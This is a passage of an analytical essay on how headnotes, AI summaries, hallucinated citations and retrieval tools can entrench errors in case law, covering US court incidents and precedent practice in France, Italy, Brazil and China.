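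Historians have good reasons to doubt the popular story that Davis created corporate constitutional rights on his own. C. Peter Magrath's 1963 biography of Waite includes letters in which Davis asked whether he had recorded the remark correctly. Waite confirmed that he had and left it to Davis whether to print it, noting that "we avoided meeting the constitutional question in the decision." So the headnote reported what the justices believed, but presented it as something they had decided. Morton Horwitz argued in *Santa Clara Revisited* (1985) that later lawyers also read too much theory into the case. In his account, the justices of 1886 could have been protecting shareholders' property, and the idea of a corporation as a being with its own rights became attached to the decision later.

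The headnote probably sped up the adoption of a rule that the Court was ready to accept anyway, but the law lost the reasoning. A court that had to decide the question would have needed to explain why corporations were covered and how far the protection went, and later judges could have tested that explanation.

In *United States v. Detroit Timber & Lumber Co.* (1906), the government relied on a headnote that overstated the decision in an earlier land case. The U.S. Supreme Court warned that a headnote "is not the work of the court" and gives only the reporter's understanding of the ruling. The Court still cites *Detroit Timber* in a notice on the summaries it issues with its opinions. Relying on summaries carries the same risk in other countries, even where the summaries are official, as in Italy and Brazil.

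An AI summary serves the same purpose as a headnote, but the tool writes a new one for each question. Every copy of the 1886 volume carried the same headnote, so critics could compare it with the opinion and argue about it in print. A faulty AI summary may have only one reader. If that reader is a law clerk, the summary's wording may end up in the judgment even though the summary itself is lost when the clerk closes the window.

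### Invented cases in judges' own orders

Judges often find invented cases before relying on them. LawNext's *AI Hallucinations Strike Again* (2025) reports that the judge in the Ontario case *Ko v. Li* found two non-existent cases in a lawyer's written argument and, on a second look after the hearing, two more faulty citations. But some invented cases have reached judges' own orders, by two main routes.

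One way mistakes spread is through orders that lawyers draft and judges sign. The practice is common in many American state courts, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025) explains. In the Georgia case, *Shahid v. Esaam*, a woman asked a trial court to reopen her divorce because her husband had announced the lawsuit in a public notice instead of having the papers delivered to her. The court refused in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. The husband's lawyer had cited both in an earlier filing and appeared to have drafted the order.

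On appeal, the lawyer didn't respond to the complaint about the two invented cases. Of the 15 case citations in the lawyer's new brief, seven were to invented cases and four were to real cases that had nothing to do with the point. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), the appeals court threw out the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500, the maximum. The appeals court made no finding about who had put the two invented cases into the order, and it only suspected that AI had produced them.

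In a California dispute over a dog called Kyra, the lawyer for the dog's owner cited two cases, *Marriage of Twigg* and *Marriage of Teegarden*, in a letter refusing to share custody. *Twigg* was a made-up case that the owner had found in an article on Reddit. *Teegarden* was a real case about financial support for a spouse, but the letter gave the wrong year and citation and attributed an unrelated ruling to it. The opposing lawyer had good reason to check the cases but instead copied both into a draft order, which the court signed.

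On appeal, the owner's lawyer cited the two cases again. When the other side finally objected that the cases were made up, the owner's lawyer insisted that *Twigg* was real and supplied more citation details, which were also false. She later told the court that, because the material was in the trial court's official record, she had assumed someone had already checked the citations. *Citation Laundering* (Mixon, 2026), written by a managing attorney at another division of the California Court of Appeal, describes how such cases gain legitimacy by passing through real legal documents.

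A California appeals court agreed that the trial court had been wrong to rely on fictional cases but left the order in place. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026), the party appealing the order had lost the right to challenge it because its lawyer had drafted it and had not objected at the time. Appeals therefore do not reliably correct even the type of error that is easiest to prove.

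Mistakes can also enter rulings through a judge's own staff. In July 2025, two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that staff had drafted with AI. A law school intern used ChatGPT for Neals's ruling, in a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix, and a law clerk used Perplexity, another AI tool, for Wingate's, according to the AI Incident Database (2025). Wingate's order named plaintiffs who did not exist, and he replaced it two days later. Reuters' *2 federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025) reported that neither ruling had gone through the usual review in chambers.

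Most of the errors in the CorMedix ruling were less obvious than an invented case. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin, who keeps a public database of such errors, lists one invented case, four false quotations from case law, one false quotation from the parties' documents and two misdescribed cases. CorMedix's lawyers wrote a letter pointing out the errors. Judge Neals withdrew the opinion without giving a reason and later issued a new one that did not mention what had happened.

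Courts elsewhere have made similar mistakes. In 2023 Brazil's National Council of Justice began investigating a federal judge whose judgment cited non-existent higher-court rulings that a staff member had obtained from ChatGPT. In India, a tax tribunal in Bengaluru withdrew its December 2024 decision in *Buckeye Trust* after readers found that it relied on judgments that did not exist.

### More than two thousand cases, mostly filings

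Charlotin's database is the most widely used count of AI fabrications in court. It had 2,334 entries in November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). That is more than three times the 712 that Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported in December 2025.

Most entries record court filings rather than judges' own writing. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, broke down the 1,492 American entries in October 2026. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. The remaining 20 or so involved others, including expert witnesses, prosecutors and judges. The exact number of judges is unclear because an entry that names both a lawyer and a judge is counted under lawyers. Cronkite News (2025) reported that two of the 324 American entries a year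 earlier concerned judges.

Charlotin's quarterly counts fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth quarter by late November. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools, though late additions could still raise the most recent figures. The counts cover errors that a court noticed and wrote about, not every false citation. There is no comparable official American figure. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told the Senate that it does not systematically track how judges respond to filings in which AI use is in question.

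Errors that are harder to see could increase even as the number of invented cases falls. In February 2026, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

### Has any court passed on another court's invention?

Important evidence for the feedback loop would be a later court relying on an invented case because an earlier court cited it, but there seems to be no published example. The California dog case came closest, but it was a lawyer who relied on the trial court's order, and the appeals court checked the order's citations.

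*Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, the most famous invented case, had an unusually good chance to spread. ChatGPT made it up, along with other cases, for the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first widely reported scandal of this kind. The judge who punished them attached the text of *Varghese* to his opinion as a warning. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis both loaded the full text of the fake, with links that led to further fakes. Within days they had added warnings and replaced the text with a picture that people can read but text searches can't match.

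By June 2026, other courts had cited *Mata* between 265 and 289 times, depending on the citator. Only one other court had cited *Varghese*, the fake case discussed in *Mata*, and it did so in an opinion disciplining a lawyer, as an example of the danger of fake cases.

Lexis and Westlaw now put a warning on decisions that discuss invented citations and try to leave those citations unlinked. They have occasionally linked one by mistake when it matched the volume and page of a real case. In June 2026, 889 decisions on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw carried a warning.

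This is reassuring about *Varghese*, which hundreds of lawyers and librarians were watching. Nobody appears to have run the same check on the thousands of less famous invented cases, and the warnings depend on a court having noticed the problem. Even so, an invented case is unlikely to spread through the feedback loop, because it has no text for a retrieval tool to find and no entry in the citation network. Each citation also gives readers another chance to look for the case and find nothing, and software can now do much of that checking automatically.

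### Real cases with the wrong meaning

Checks that catch an invented case can miss a real one that is misdescribed, because its name and citation are genuine and a citator will report that it is still good law. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns that even skimming the case may not reveal the error, because the case often comes from a related area of law. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* explains that a database lookup can find invented citations and mismatched names, but finding a misquotation or a false account of the ruling requires access to the opinion itself.

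The best-known measurement of hallucination in paid legal research tools, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), is now dated. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere put more than 200 legal questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, although their makers had advertised that searching real documents would avoid or eliminate the problem. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, and Westlaw's tool answered 42% accurately.

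A real citation can hide a false statement. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, the tool replied with a real decision from Virginia that another judge had written. A user who checked only that the link worked and the case existed would have found nothing wrong.

The models and products have changed greatly since then, so the old percentages are a poor guide to today's error rates, but this type of error is still possible.

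Repetition makes these errors harder to correct. Suppose a court describes a decision wrongly and ten later judgments copy the description. A search tool that uses citation context will then match the decision to queries about a rule the decision never laid down. If a language model processes the results, its input will include eleven judgments that agree on the wrong description. The original opinion still contains the correct ruling, but a reader has to trust it over eleven more recent accounts.

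### Decisions that have lost their force

Outdated decisions are often famous, as the high authority scores of overruled Supreme Court cases showed. A tool that gives weight to past citations will therefore tend to rank these decisions highly unless it uses a citator to move them down the results.

Citators work best when a higher court explicitly overrules a case. They are less helpful when a decision covers several points and only one of them is no longer good law, or when a new statute removes the decision's legal basis without mentioning the decision. The reader then has to work out whether the citator's warning applies to the point at issue.

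*Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) used 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases to test whether language models could tell from the opinions themselves when one case had overruled another. The models did worse on older cases than on modern ones. In open-ended tasks, they sometimes named impossible pairs, in which the overruling case came before the case it supposedly overruled. Newer models have since replaced those tested.

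Stronger models still make the mistake in longer tasks. In 2026, Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, tested models on writing legal briefs. Hicks reports that even the strongest sometimes relied on decisions that a court had set aside. In part of the test, the models searched the Free Law Project's database, which doesn't yet have a finished citator, so some of the failures may have come from missing information rather than poor reasoning. A commercial product with a citator might do better, but only if the model uses the citator to check every case it relies on.

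### When the earlier court was wrong

Lookups and citators cannot detect that a decision rests on an unpersuasive argument or a false fact, because the case is real, accurately described and still in force. In *McKune v. Lile* (2002), a case about a Kansas prison's treatment programme, the leading opinion in the US Supreme Court described the risk that sex offenders would reoffend as "frightening and high", and gave an estimate of up to 80% for those who had not received treatment. *"Frightening and High"* (2015), by Ira and Tara Ellman, traced that figure to a government manual, which had taken it from a 1986 article in a popular psychology magazine. The article offered no data for it.

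A year after *McKune*, the Court quoted the phrase when it upheld Alaska's public register of sex offenders, and dozens of lower courts have quoted it since. A judge who checked the citation would have found those exact words in a Supreme Court opinion. To find the mistake, someone had to trace the phrase to sources outside the law, which judges rarely have time to do for a background fact. An AI tool with access to the research literature could do it in minutes, but only if someone asked it to question the precedent instead of summarizing it.

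AI systems may also copy a wrong result from a similar past case. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, using refund, warranty and insurance requests under written rules rather than court cases. They chose 65 requests that the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. They showed a model each request with three nearly identical past cases, then changed the recorded outcome of those cases from denied to approved without changing the facts.

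In one example, a guest wanted a refund from Airbnb because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. When given no past cases, DeepSeek approved the request in three of six attempts. When given three weaker complaints marked as denied, it never approved the request, and when the same three were marked as approved, it approved the request every time.

| Model | Change in approval rate when past outcomes switch to "approved" (percentage points) |
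|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 (not clearly different from zero) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 (not clearly different from zero) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 (not clearly different from zero) |

Four of the seven models followed the recorded outcomes. The researchers detected no effect in the other three, including the largest Claude and GPT models tested. Warning DeepSeek that past decisions might be wrong reduced the effect from 39.0 points to 21.8, while telling it not to rely on them reduced it only to 29.1.

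The researchers also let a keyword search choose the past cases from a collection of 780, as a real system would. When they reversed every recorded outcome, DeepSeek's approval rate moved 24.9 points towards the wrong outcomes. When they also removed near-copies of each request, the shift was 15.6 points. Lawsuits are seldom near-copies of each other, though appeals over standard contracts or benefit rules can come close, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide to what might happen in law.

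The search results also affected larger models. When the retrieved cases carried the correct outcomes, Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with human reviewers 19.7 points less often than when it saw no past cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol 15.4 points less often. The facts of the past cases seem to have affected their judgment. When the past requests had no outcomes attached, all six Claude and GPT models were less likely to approve the close call after seeing strong requests than after seeing weak ones, perhaps because the close call looked poor by comparison. A retrieval tool could therefore influence a model's answer through its choice of cases, even if the model ignores how those cases ended.

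Another reason the experiment is a limited guide to courts is that the written rules decided each request, so a model that gave weight to a wrong past outcome was making a mistake. A common-law judge must often follow a higher court's decision even when it seems wrong, so a model that disregarded every doubtful precedent would give that judge bad advice.

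## What changes where precedent is not formally binding?

A French judge who believes a higher court misread the law may usually rule differently. Since 1804, Article 5 of the Civil Code has forbidden judges from setting general rules when they decide a case, so a ruling settles only the dispute between its parties. The Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, also quashes judgments whose only reason is that another court decided a similar case the same way. Judges have to explain how the law applies to the facts in front of them.

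Even so, French courts mostly follow the Cour de cassation. A judge who departs from its rulings can expect an appeal and probably a reversal. If the Cour de cassation's full assembly sends a case back, the receiving court must follow the assembly on the point of law. Statutes also leave gaps, and Article 4 of the Code exposes judges to prosecution if they refuse to decide because the law is silent or unclear. An earlier ruling on the same question is often the easiest place to find an answer.

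Feedback loops could be weaker or stronger where precedent is not formally binding. A civil-law judge is free to ignore a decision that a search tool ranks highly, which should limit the tool's influence somewhat. But in these systems a line of decisions gains weight as courts repeat it, so a tool that encourages repetition could give a rule authority it did not have before.

### How repetition creates authority

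Some countries define case law partly by repetition. Spain's Civil Code gives a supplementary role to the doctrine that its Supreme Court establishes "repeatedly", which Spanish lawyers traditionally take to mean in at least two rulings. Under Mexico's statute on constitutional complaints, five federal appeals court rulings to the same effect, with no contrary ruling in between, create a rule that binds lower courts.

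Louisiana, whose private law comes from French and Spanish law, has its own version of settled case law. The state's Civil Code lists only legislation and custom as sources of law, but a long series of decisions with the same reasoning carries considerable persuasive weight. In *Doerr v. Mobil Oil* (2000), the Louisiana Supreme Court abandoned its reading of a pollution clause in insurance contracts less than two years after adopting it. It could do so easily because a single ruling did not amount to settled case law.

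German judges are subject only to the law, and higher-court rulings generally do not bind them in other cases, except those of the Federal Constitutional Court. In practice they rely on consistent case law (*ständige Rechtsprechung*) and on the prevailing opinion (*herrschende Meinung*), which includes the views of scholars as well as courts. No official rule sets how many authors must hold an opinion for it to prevail, so lawyers often take the label from a standard commentary. The commentary cites judgments, judges cite the commentary, and the next edition cites their judgments. This loop is much older than AI, but a language model trained on such texts will have processed far more statements of the prevailing opinion than of competing ones.

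Under the Mexican rule, a search tool could make a line of rulings more likely to become binding. Suppose a court has ruled once on a question and follows that ruling in each later case with a probability of 70%. The chance that it does so in all of the next four cases, which would complete the line, is 0.7⁴, or 24%. If a tool that always displays the first ruling raises the probability in each case to 90%, the chance of completing the line rises to 66%. In a common-law system, a higher court's first ruling binds the courts below at once, so repetition adds nothing to its formal force.

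Repetition also makes a rule look better tested than it is. As in a cascade, twenty judges who copied the first one provide much weaker evidence than twenty who each worked through the statute. Statisticians can express the difference as an effective number of independent opinions:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of decisions and *r* is the correlation between the judges' errors. If *r* is zero, twenty decisions count as twenty. If *r* is 0.5, they count as about 1.9, and adding more decisions could never raise the total above two. Nobody has measured *r* in a court, but judges who all read the same AI summary would probably raise it.

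A sentence can gain force through repetition, as happened at the Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law for 27 mostly civil-law countries. In *Grzelczyk* (2001), a case about a student's benefits, the court described EU citizenship as destined to be the fundamental status of nationals of the member states. Later judgments repeated the sentence. In *Ruiz Zambrano* (2011), the court introduced it with "As the Court has stated several times" and ruled that Belgium could not refuse residence to the Colombian father of two Belgian children. The repeated sentence was not the only ground for the ruling, and the court may have had good reasons for the result, but the judgment gave very little other explanation for an important new right.

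### The judge who can say no

A judge who is free to depart from precedent can correct a mistake without waiting for a higher court. Unlike a bankruptcy judge bound by *Brunner*, a civil-law judge can go back to the statute, whose text does not change with the search ranking. The two-decision model counts this as independent research, so each judge who does it lowers *L*, the share of citations that follows the tool.

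Many lower French courts used this freedom to reject *Desmares* (1982), a Cour de cassation ruling about two pedestrians hit by a car. Under the ruling, an injured person's own carelessness no longer reduced their compensation unless it had been impossible to foresee or avoid. In 1985 parliament passed a statute on road accidents, and in 1987 the Cour de cassation abandoned the *Desmares* rule for other accidents too. In *Keck* (1993), a case about French shops that resold goods at a loss, the EU court also narrowed its established case law on trade barriers and said it was deciding "contrary to what has previously been decided".

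This protection depends on judges having the time and a reason to read the statute afresh. German courts hold lawyers liable for losses caused by ignoring the highest courts' case law, so lawyers have to base their advice on a line of decisions even if they think it is wrong. The statute may also offer so little guidance that judges who go back to it soon return to the earlier decisions. The *Desmares* dispute, for example, concerned a few words from 1804 about damage caused by things in a person's keeping, from which the courts had built a whole body of law.

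Departures from precedent also need to be visible. The lower courts' resistance to *Desmares* mattered because lawyers and scholars noticed it. If a search tool ranks the high court's ruling first and puts the lower-court judgments that resisted it on page four, that resistance could look like a handful of mistakes.

### What the citation networks show

The available studies do not show that citation networks are flatter in civil-law systems than in the United States. They should be flatter if the freedom to depart from precedent keeps citations spread out. The Dutch Supreme Court's network had the same skew as that of the US Supreme Court, and Agnoloni and Pagallo (2015), in *The case law of the Italian Constitutional Court, its power laws, and the web of scholarly opinions*, found a similar pattern of a few heavily cited decisions in Italy.

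To help pick out important decisions from the mass that courts now publish online, the Dutch researcher Marc van Opijnen built a model that estimates how likely later sources are to cite a decision. *A Model for Automated Rating of Case Law* (2013) describes the features it uses, such as whether legal journals had published the decision. Journal publication may predict citation because editors are good at recognizing important decisions, or because publication makes decisions important by putting them in front of judges. The Irish Wikipedia trial suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right, but a model that predicts citations can't distinguish between the two. A search tool that ranked decisions by such a score would extend the influence of the editors' choices to readers who never open the journals.

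The EU court has no formal duty to follow its own judgments. In *Goodbye van Gend en Loos, Hello Bosman?* (2014), Mattias Derlén and Johan Lindholm, who have done much of the network research on the court, compared the judgments that textbooks treat as landmarks with those central to the court's citations. They found that *Van Gend en Loos* (1963), which established that individuals can rely on EU law in national courts, was less central than its fame would suggest, while *Bosman* (1995), about the transfer of footballers between clubs, was more central. A tool that follows citations and a language model that learned from textbooks could therefore favour different decisions.

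Derlén and Lindholm's *Peek-A-Boo, It's a Case Law System!* (2017) compared the EU court's citation network with that of the US Supreme Court and found that the two courts use precedent in similar ways. But their *Characteristics of Precedent* (2015) found that case law mattered more in some EU court cases than in others. It mattered most when national courts had asked for an interpretation of EU law, particularly on free movement and competition, and much less when the European Commission won a case against a member state for breaking EU law. A feedback loop would therefore have more scope to affect the first kind of case.

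In *Precedent in International Courts*, Lupu and Voeten (2012) studied the European Court of Human Rights, which is not strictly bound by its past judgments. The court chose precedents by legal issue, not by the country the case came from, and it tied its judgments more carefully to earlier ones when it had most to gain from persuading national judges. On this account, courts cite partly to convince other courts, and a well-known precedent will often be more convincing than an obscure one.

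These findings weigh against the idea that citations concentrate only where precedent binds. They are weaker evidence of whether ordinary civil-law judges use their freedom to depart from precedent, because almost all the data come from high courts citing themselves. The similarity between the US Supreme Court and the EU court is also limited evidence, because both courts are free to depart from their own decisions. A better test would compare trial judges in a civil-law country and a common-law country on questions where the law leaves both a choice.

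French judgments would be hard to include in such a test. Before the Cour de cassation changed its drafting style in 2019, it rarely cited its own precedents and instead repeated their wording. A tool that ranks by citation count would have few citations to work with, but one that matches text would still favour a formula that appears in hundreds of judgments.

### Summaries with an official stamp

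In civil-law systems, readers often see an official summary of a decision before the decision itself. At Italy's Corte di cassazione, an office called the Massimario selects decisions and writes *massime*, short statements of the legal principle that usually leave out most of the facts. Italian lawyers have long complained that some *massime* misstate the decisions they summarize, and call these *massime mentitorie*, or lying headnotes. A *massima* may present a passing remark as a rule, or state a principle more broadly than the facts of the case supported.

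Italian procedure makes such errors more dangerous. A French judgment can't rest on an earlier decision alone, but an Italian judge may partly justify a ruling by citing earlier decisions that reached the same conclusion. The Corte di cassazione can also reject an appeal as inadmissible if the judgment agrees with its case law and the appellant offers no reason to change it. If several courts copy an inaccurate *massima*, the mistake starts to look like settled case law, and the losing party has to argue against a line of decisions.

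Brazil's equivalent is the *ementa*, which every judgment by a panel of judges must include. The courts' standard format now sets out the case, the question, the reasons, the result and any general thesis, followed by the main statutes and precedents cited. At the Supreme Federal Court (STF), which decides constitutional cases, a generative AI tool called MARIA has helped write *ementas* since December 2024. Correio da Manhã (2024) reported that staff can revise MARIA's drafts in the court's electronic case system.

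Burgos (2026), in *Inteligência artificial generativa e a redação de ementas no Supremo Tribunal Federal*, tested MARIA on 17 constitutional challenges to laws, all published in the four months before the tool's launch. Burgos compared each case's human-written *ementa* with an unedited one from MARIA, using ten criteria for structure, content and language. MARIA's *ementas* were about as faithful to the judgments as the human-written ones, with one factual hallucination in the 17 cases. Their weaknesses were mainly in how they communicated the content, and some were better than the published versions.

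One error in 17 is reassuring, but a sample this small is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from well under 1% to almost 29%. Two other findings matter more for the feedback loop. MARIA produced different *ementas* for two cases with identical written opinions from the judge, and it sometimes formulated a thesis on its own. Later courts are more likely to copy the thesis than any other sentence, so whoever reviews the draft needs to check that the judges adopted it. The list of precedents at the end also gives MARIA a small but direct influence on which cases later readers see.

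### Prediction and disagreement in France

French lawyers have mostly argued about software that predicts the outcome of a case from thousands of past judgments, rather than about search tools. The magistrate Antoine Garapon warned of a herd effect, in which judges who see what their colleagues usually award feel pressure to do the same. This can happen even if the judge cites no precedent.

A small example shows how the range of decisions could shrink. Suppose three judges would award €6,000, €10,000 and €14,000 for the same injury, and the software shows each of them the average, €10,000. If each moves halfway towards it, the awards become €8,000, €10,000 and €12,000. The software then learns from the new awards and reports a range half as wide. After two more rounds, the highest and lowest awards are only €1,000 apart. The average hasn't changed, so if €10,000 was too low, the judges have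 converged on an amount that is too low.

Convergence also has benefits, because an injured person's compensation shouldn't depend on which judge hears the case. French courts already use unofficial scales for this reason, within limits. In 2013 the Cour de cassation quashed a judgment that had based child support on a Ministry of Justice table, because the judge should have looked at the parents' means and the child's needs. The same objection would apply to a judge who simply adopted a predicted average.

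There is little evidence of a herd effect so far. When the appeals courts in Rennes and Douai tried the prediction tool Predictice in 2017, the judges found that it added nothing useful to the tools they already had. But this was a short trial of an early product, so it is weak evidence about current models. In 2019 France made it a crime to use judges' names to analyse or predict how individual judges decide. The ban makes it harder for lawyers to pressure a judge by citing the judge's record, but it also makes it harder for outside researchers to see whether particular judges have moved towards the average.

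AI can also help courts find disagreement that a ranking would hide. The Cour de cassation resolves conflicts in which courts apply the same legal text differently. Its experts look for similar rulings by comparing summaries and strings of keywords, which they write by hand and only for some rulings. Charmet and colleagues (2022), in *Complex Labelling and Similarity Prediction in Legal Texts*, trained models to generate the missing keywords, then used those keywords to measure how similar two rulings were. With the generated keywords, the similarity scores agreed better with human judgments.

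The system finds pairs of similar rulings, which a person must then read to see whether they conflict. This could counteract the feedback loop by drawing attention to minority rulings that contradict well-known ones. But once the court notices a conflict, it normally chooses one side. Conflict detection can therefore stop a mistake from spreading unnoticed and still leave fewer competing rules in use.

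### Brazil adds binding precedents and AI

Brazil is a civil-law country but has moved towards binding precedent to cope with more than 80 million pending cases. Courts often decided identical disputes in opposite ways, which critics called "lottery case law" because the result depended on which judge received the file. In CONPEDI's *Direito, Governança e Novas Tecnologias IV* (2026), a collection of Brazilian conference papers, Rodrigo de Carvalho Assumpção describes how the 2015 Code of Civil Procedure addressed this. Article 926 requires courts to keep their case law uniform, stable and coherent. Article 927 lists the decisions that judges must observe, including rulings by the Supreme Federal Court (STF) on whether laws are constitutional and the theses that high courts adopt in repetitive cases.

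In a repetitive case, a high court selects a few appeals that raise the same question, adopts a general thesis and has the lower courts apply it to all the others. The Superior Court of Justice (STJ), Brazil's highest court for non-constitutional federal law, ruled on 39 such questions in the first half of 2026, according to the law firm BMA. A judge can't choose a different thesis just because a search tool ranks it higher. But someone still has to decide whether the facts of a new case fit the thesis, and Brazilian courts use AI at that stage.

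Assumpção identifies four points where courts can use AI: selecting cases when a court is preparing a thesis, applying the thesis to cases waiting for it, matching future cases to it, and flagging cases that differ or a thesis that is out of date. The first three tend to extend a thesis to more cases, while the fourth can limit its spread. An STJ system called Athos already looks for possible distinctions as well as similar cases. If the software wrongly matches a case to a thesis, the party has to show that the case is different, often without knowing why the software made the match.

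The STJ has gone further than the STF in using AI to draft decisions. The STF's tool, MARIA, can also propose draft decisions, but the court's president at the time, Luís Roberto Barroso, did not release that function. He explains in *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário* (Barroso and Mello, 2025) that the idea was not yet mature but will one day be inevitable. The article also warns that heavy caseloads and the way courts measure performance could encourage judges to accept whatever the machine suggests.

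The STJ launched its own generative tool, STJ Logos, in February 2025. Logos analyses case files, helps draft decisions and can search the court's case law using plain-language questions. By June 2026, the court had drafted 261,117 decisions with help from Logos's main features, according to the STJ's *Relatório do Presidente* (2026). The court issued 781,783 decisions in 2025. At that pace, Logos would have contributed to roughly a quarter of all decisions since its launch.

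Chambers that used Logos for at least a quarter of their drafts issued about 25% more decisions in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2024. This doesn't show that Logos caused the increase, because over the same two years the court also called in 350 temporary judges to help the chambers and hired 214 employees, most of them for the chambers. The figure also doesn't measure whether the drafts cited a wider or narrower set of precedents.

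Other parts of the STJ's system tighten the feedback loop. AI now writes index records for some of the criminal panels' judgments, and the court keeps two searchable collections, one fully automated and one prepared by analysts. The court also encourages chambers to share the instructions they give Logos. This spreads good methods, but it would also spread any instruction that leads Logos to the same few precedents. In January 2026, the STJ's *Reunião da Comissão de Tecnologia da Informação, Inteligência Artificial e Segurança Cibernética* (2026) recorded a plan to extend the data behind its automatic suggestions to about 30 million documents, including decisions by single judges. The larger collection could make obscure decisions easier to find, but it could also include many decisions that Logos helped write.

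In *Jurisprudência sintética e hermenêutica*, the Goiás appeals judge Jeronymo Pedro Villas Boas (2026) calls the possible result "synthetic jurisprudence". He describes models producing decisions that go into databases, then using patterns in those decisions to produce new ones. Binding case law would become rigid, because models would repeat an old thesis even when the facts or society had changed. Persuasive case law would become poorer, because fewer of the legitimate disagreements that sustain it would appear.

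Villas Boas makes a philosophical argument without measurements. The STJ's documents support part of it, because they describe an AI system that draws on past decisions and helps write new ones. They don't show that judges accept the drafts unchanged or that judges now cite a narrower range of precedents. Villas Boas also assumes that the model itself tends towards repetition, but a chamber could instruct Logos to look for differences between the case and the thesis, as Athos does.

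Brazilian law gives the parties one defence. Cardoso (2026), in *O dever de fundamentação e o uso de inteligência artificial*, points out that under Article 489 of the procedure code, a decision is not properly reasoned if it cites a precedent only in general terms or ignores an argument that could change the result. Cardoso, a federal judge, fears that repeated patterns could "fossilise" the law and that a judge might approve a draft without working through its reasoning. National rules on AI in the courts require human review, but a fluent draft can make a superficial review hard to detect.

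Appeals may also catch fewer of these errors in future. A 2026 statute allows the STJ to hear an ordinary appeal on federal law only if the question is important enough. The court receives more than 500,000 cases a year and has 33 judges, so it needs a filter. But a mistake that AI repeats across thousands of small cases might never seem important enough in any one case for the court to hear the appeal.

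The STJ wants AI to help make its case law more uniform. Minutes published by the STJ (2026) record a discussion in May about grouping cases automatically by subject for this purpose, so that identical claims would not go to different chambers. A fall in the variety of its decisions would therefore be partly a success. To recognize harmful narrowing, researchers would have to separate cases that were identical from those that only looked identical in a summary.

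### China's duty to search

Chinese courts now require a search for earlier decisions in some cases. China has a civil-law system, and court rules discouraged or even prohibited references to past decisions in judgments until 2010. That year the Supreme People's Court created Guiding Cases, which are decisions that it selects from any court, edits and publishes for other courts to use. It had published 229 by May 2024.

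In July 2020 the court added a wider duty to search for similar cases. The Library of Congress' *China* (2020) sets out its terms. Judges must search if the rules are unclear or courts have applied them inconsistently, if they propose to send the case to a judges' meeting or the court's adjudication committee, or if a court president or division head orders a search. They must look in this order:

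1. Guiding Cases
2. Other model cases and judgments of the Supreme People's Court
3. Reference cases and judgments of the province's high court
4. Judgments of the next higher court and of the judge's own court

A judge who finds a similar case at one level may stop searching. Except with Guiding Cases, judges should prefer decisions from the previous three years. Judges are personally responsible for the accuracy of the search. If a party relies on a Guiding Case, the judgment must state whether the court followed it and why.

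The rules work like a published ranking formula that gives no weight to citations. Allowing a search to stop early concentrates attention on the top-ranked decisions, much as a tool that shows only the leading decision would. The three-year preference spreads attention out, because an ordinary judgment can't build up a lead over decades. A newer judgment may still repeat an older one's reasoning, however, which leaves the legal rule unchanged.

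How strongly Guiding Cases bind is less clear. In the Library of Congress's translation, a court "should refer to" them. The Supreme People's Court's own English summary, republished in China Daily's *SPC issues guidance on case retrieval for consistency in legal decisions* (2020), uses the stronger phrase "must comply with". The Chinese verb, *canzhao*, means roughly to consult and follow. Judges may give a Guiding Case as a reason for a decision but not as its legal basis, which must come from legislation or the court's formal interpretations. Similar cases from the other levels are only for consideration. According to the Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People's Court's new guidance on similar case search* (2020), the Court approves of judges filling gaps in legislation with principles from earlier cases, but the guidance does not turn China into a common-law country.

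The measured effects are modest. In 2020, the peak year to that point, 2,215 judgments referred to a Guiding Case, or about one for every 13,000 of the 28.7 million cases that Chinese courts resolved. By the end of 2022, fewer than half of China's roughly 3,500 courts had ever cited one. Judges who used Guiding Cases often read them narrowly, and lower courts did not treat them as binding in practice. The search duty is more visible in judgments. By January 2022, about eighteen months after it took effect, researchers could find 5,311 judgments in the national online database that mentioned a similar-case search, though many of these may only record that a party asked for one.

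Text comparisons suggest that judges borrow from Guiding Cases without citing them far more often than they cite them. As in France, a study that counted only citations would therefore miss much of any feedback loop. Researchers could use the same text comparisons to look for a loop, although shared wording may also come from the statute that both judgments apply.

In February 2024 China's Supreme People's Court opened the People's Court Case Database to the public with 3,711 cases. It contains Guiding Cases and reference cases that the court has reviewed. Operating rules issued that May require judges at every level to search the database when they hear a case and to refer to similar cases in it. Judges may draw on the reasoning of those cases but can't use them as the legal basis for a decision. If a party relies on one, the judge must respond. Guidance from 2020 had required a search only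 in certain situations.

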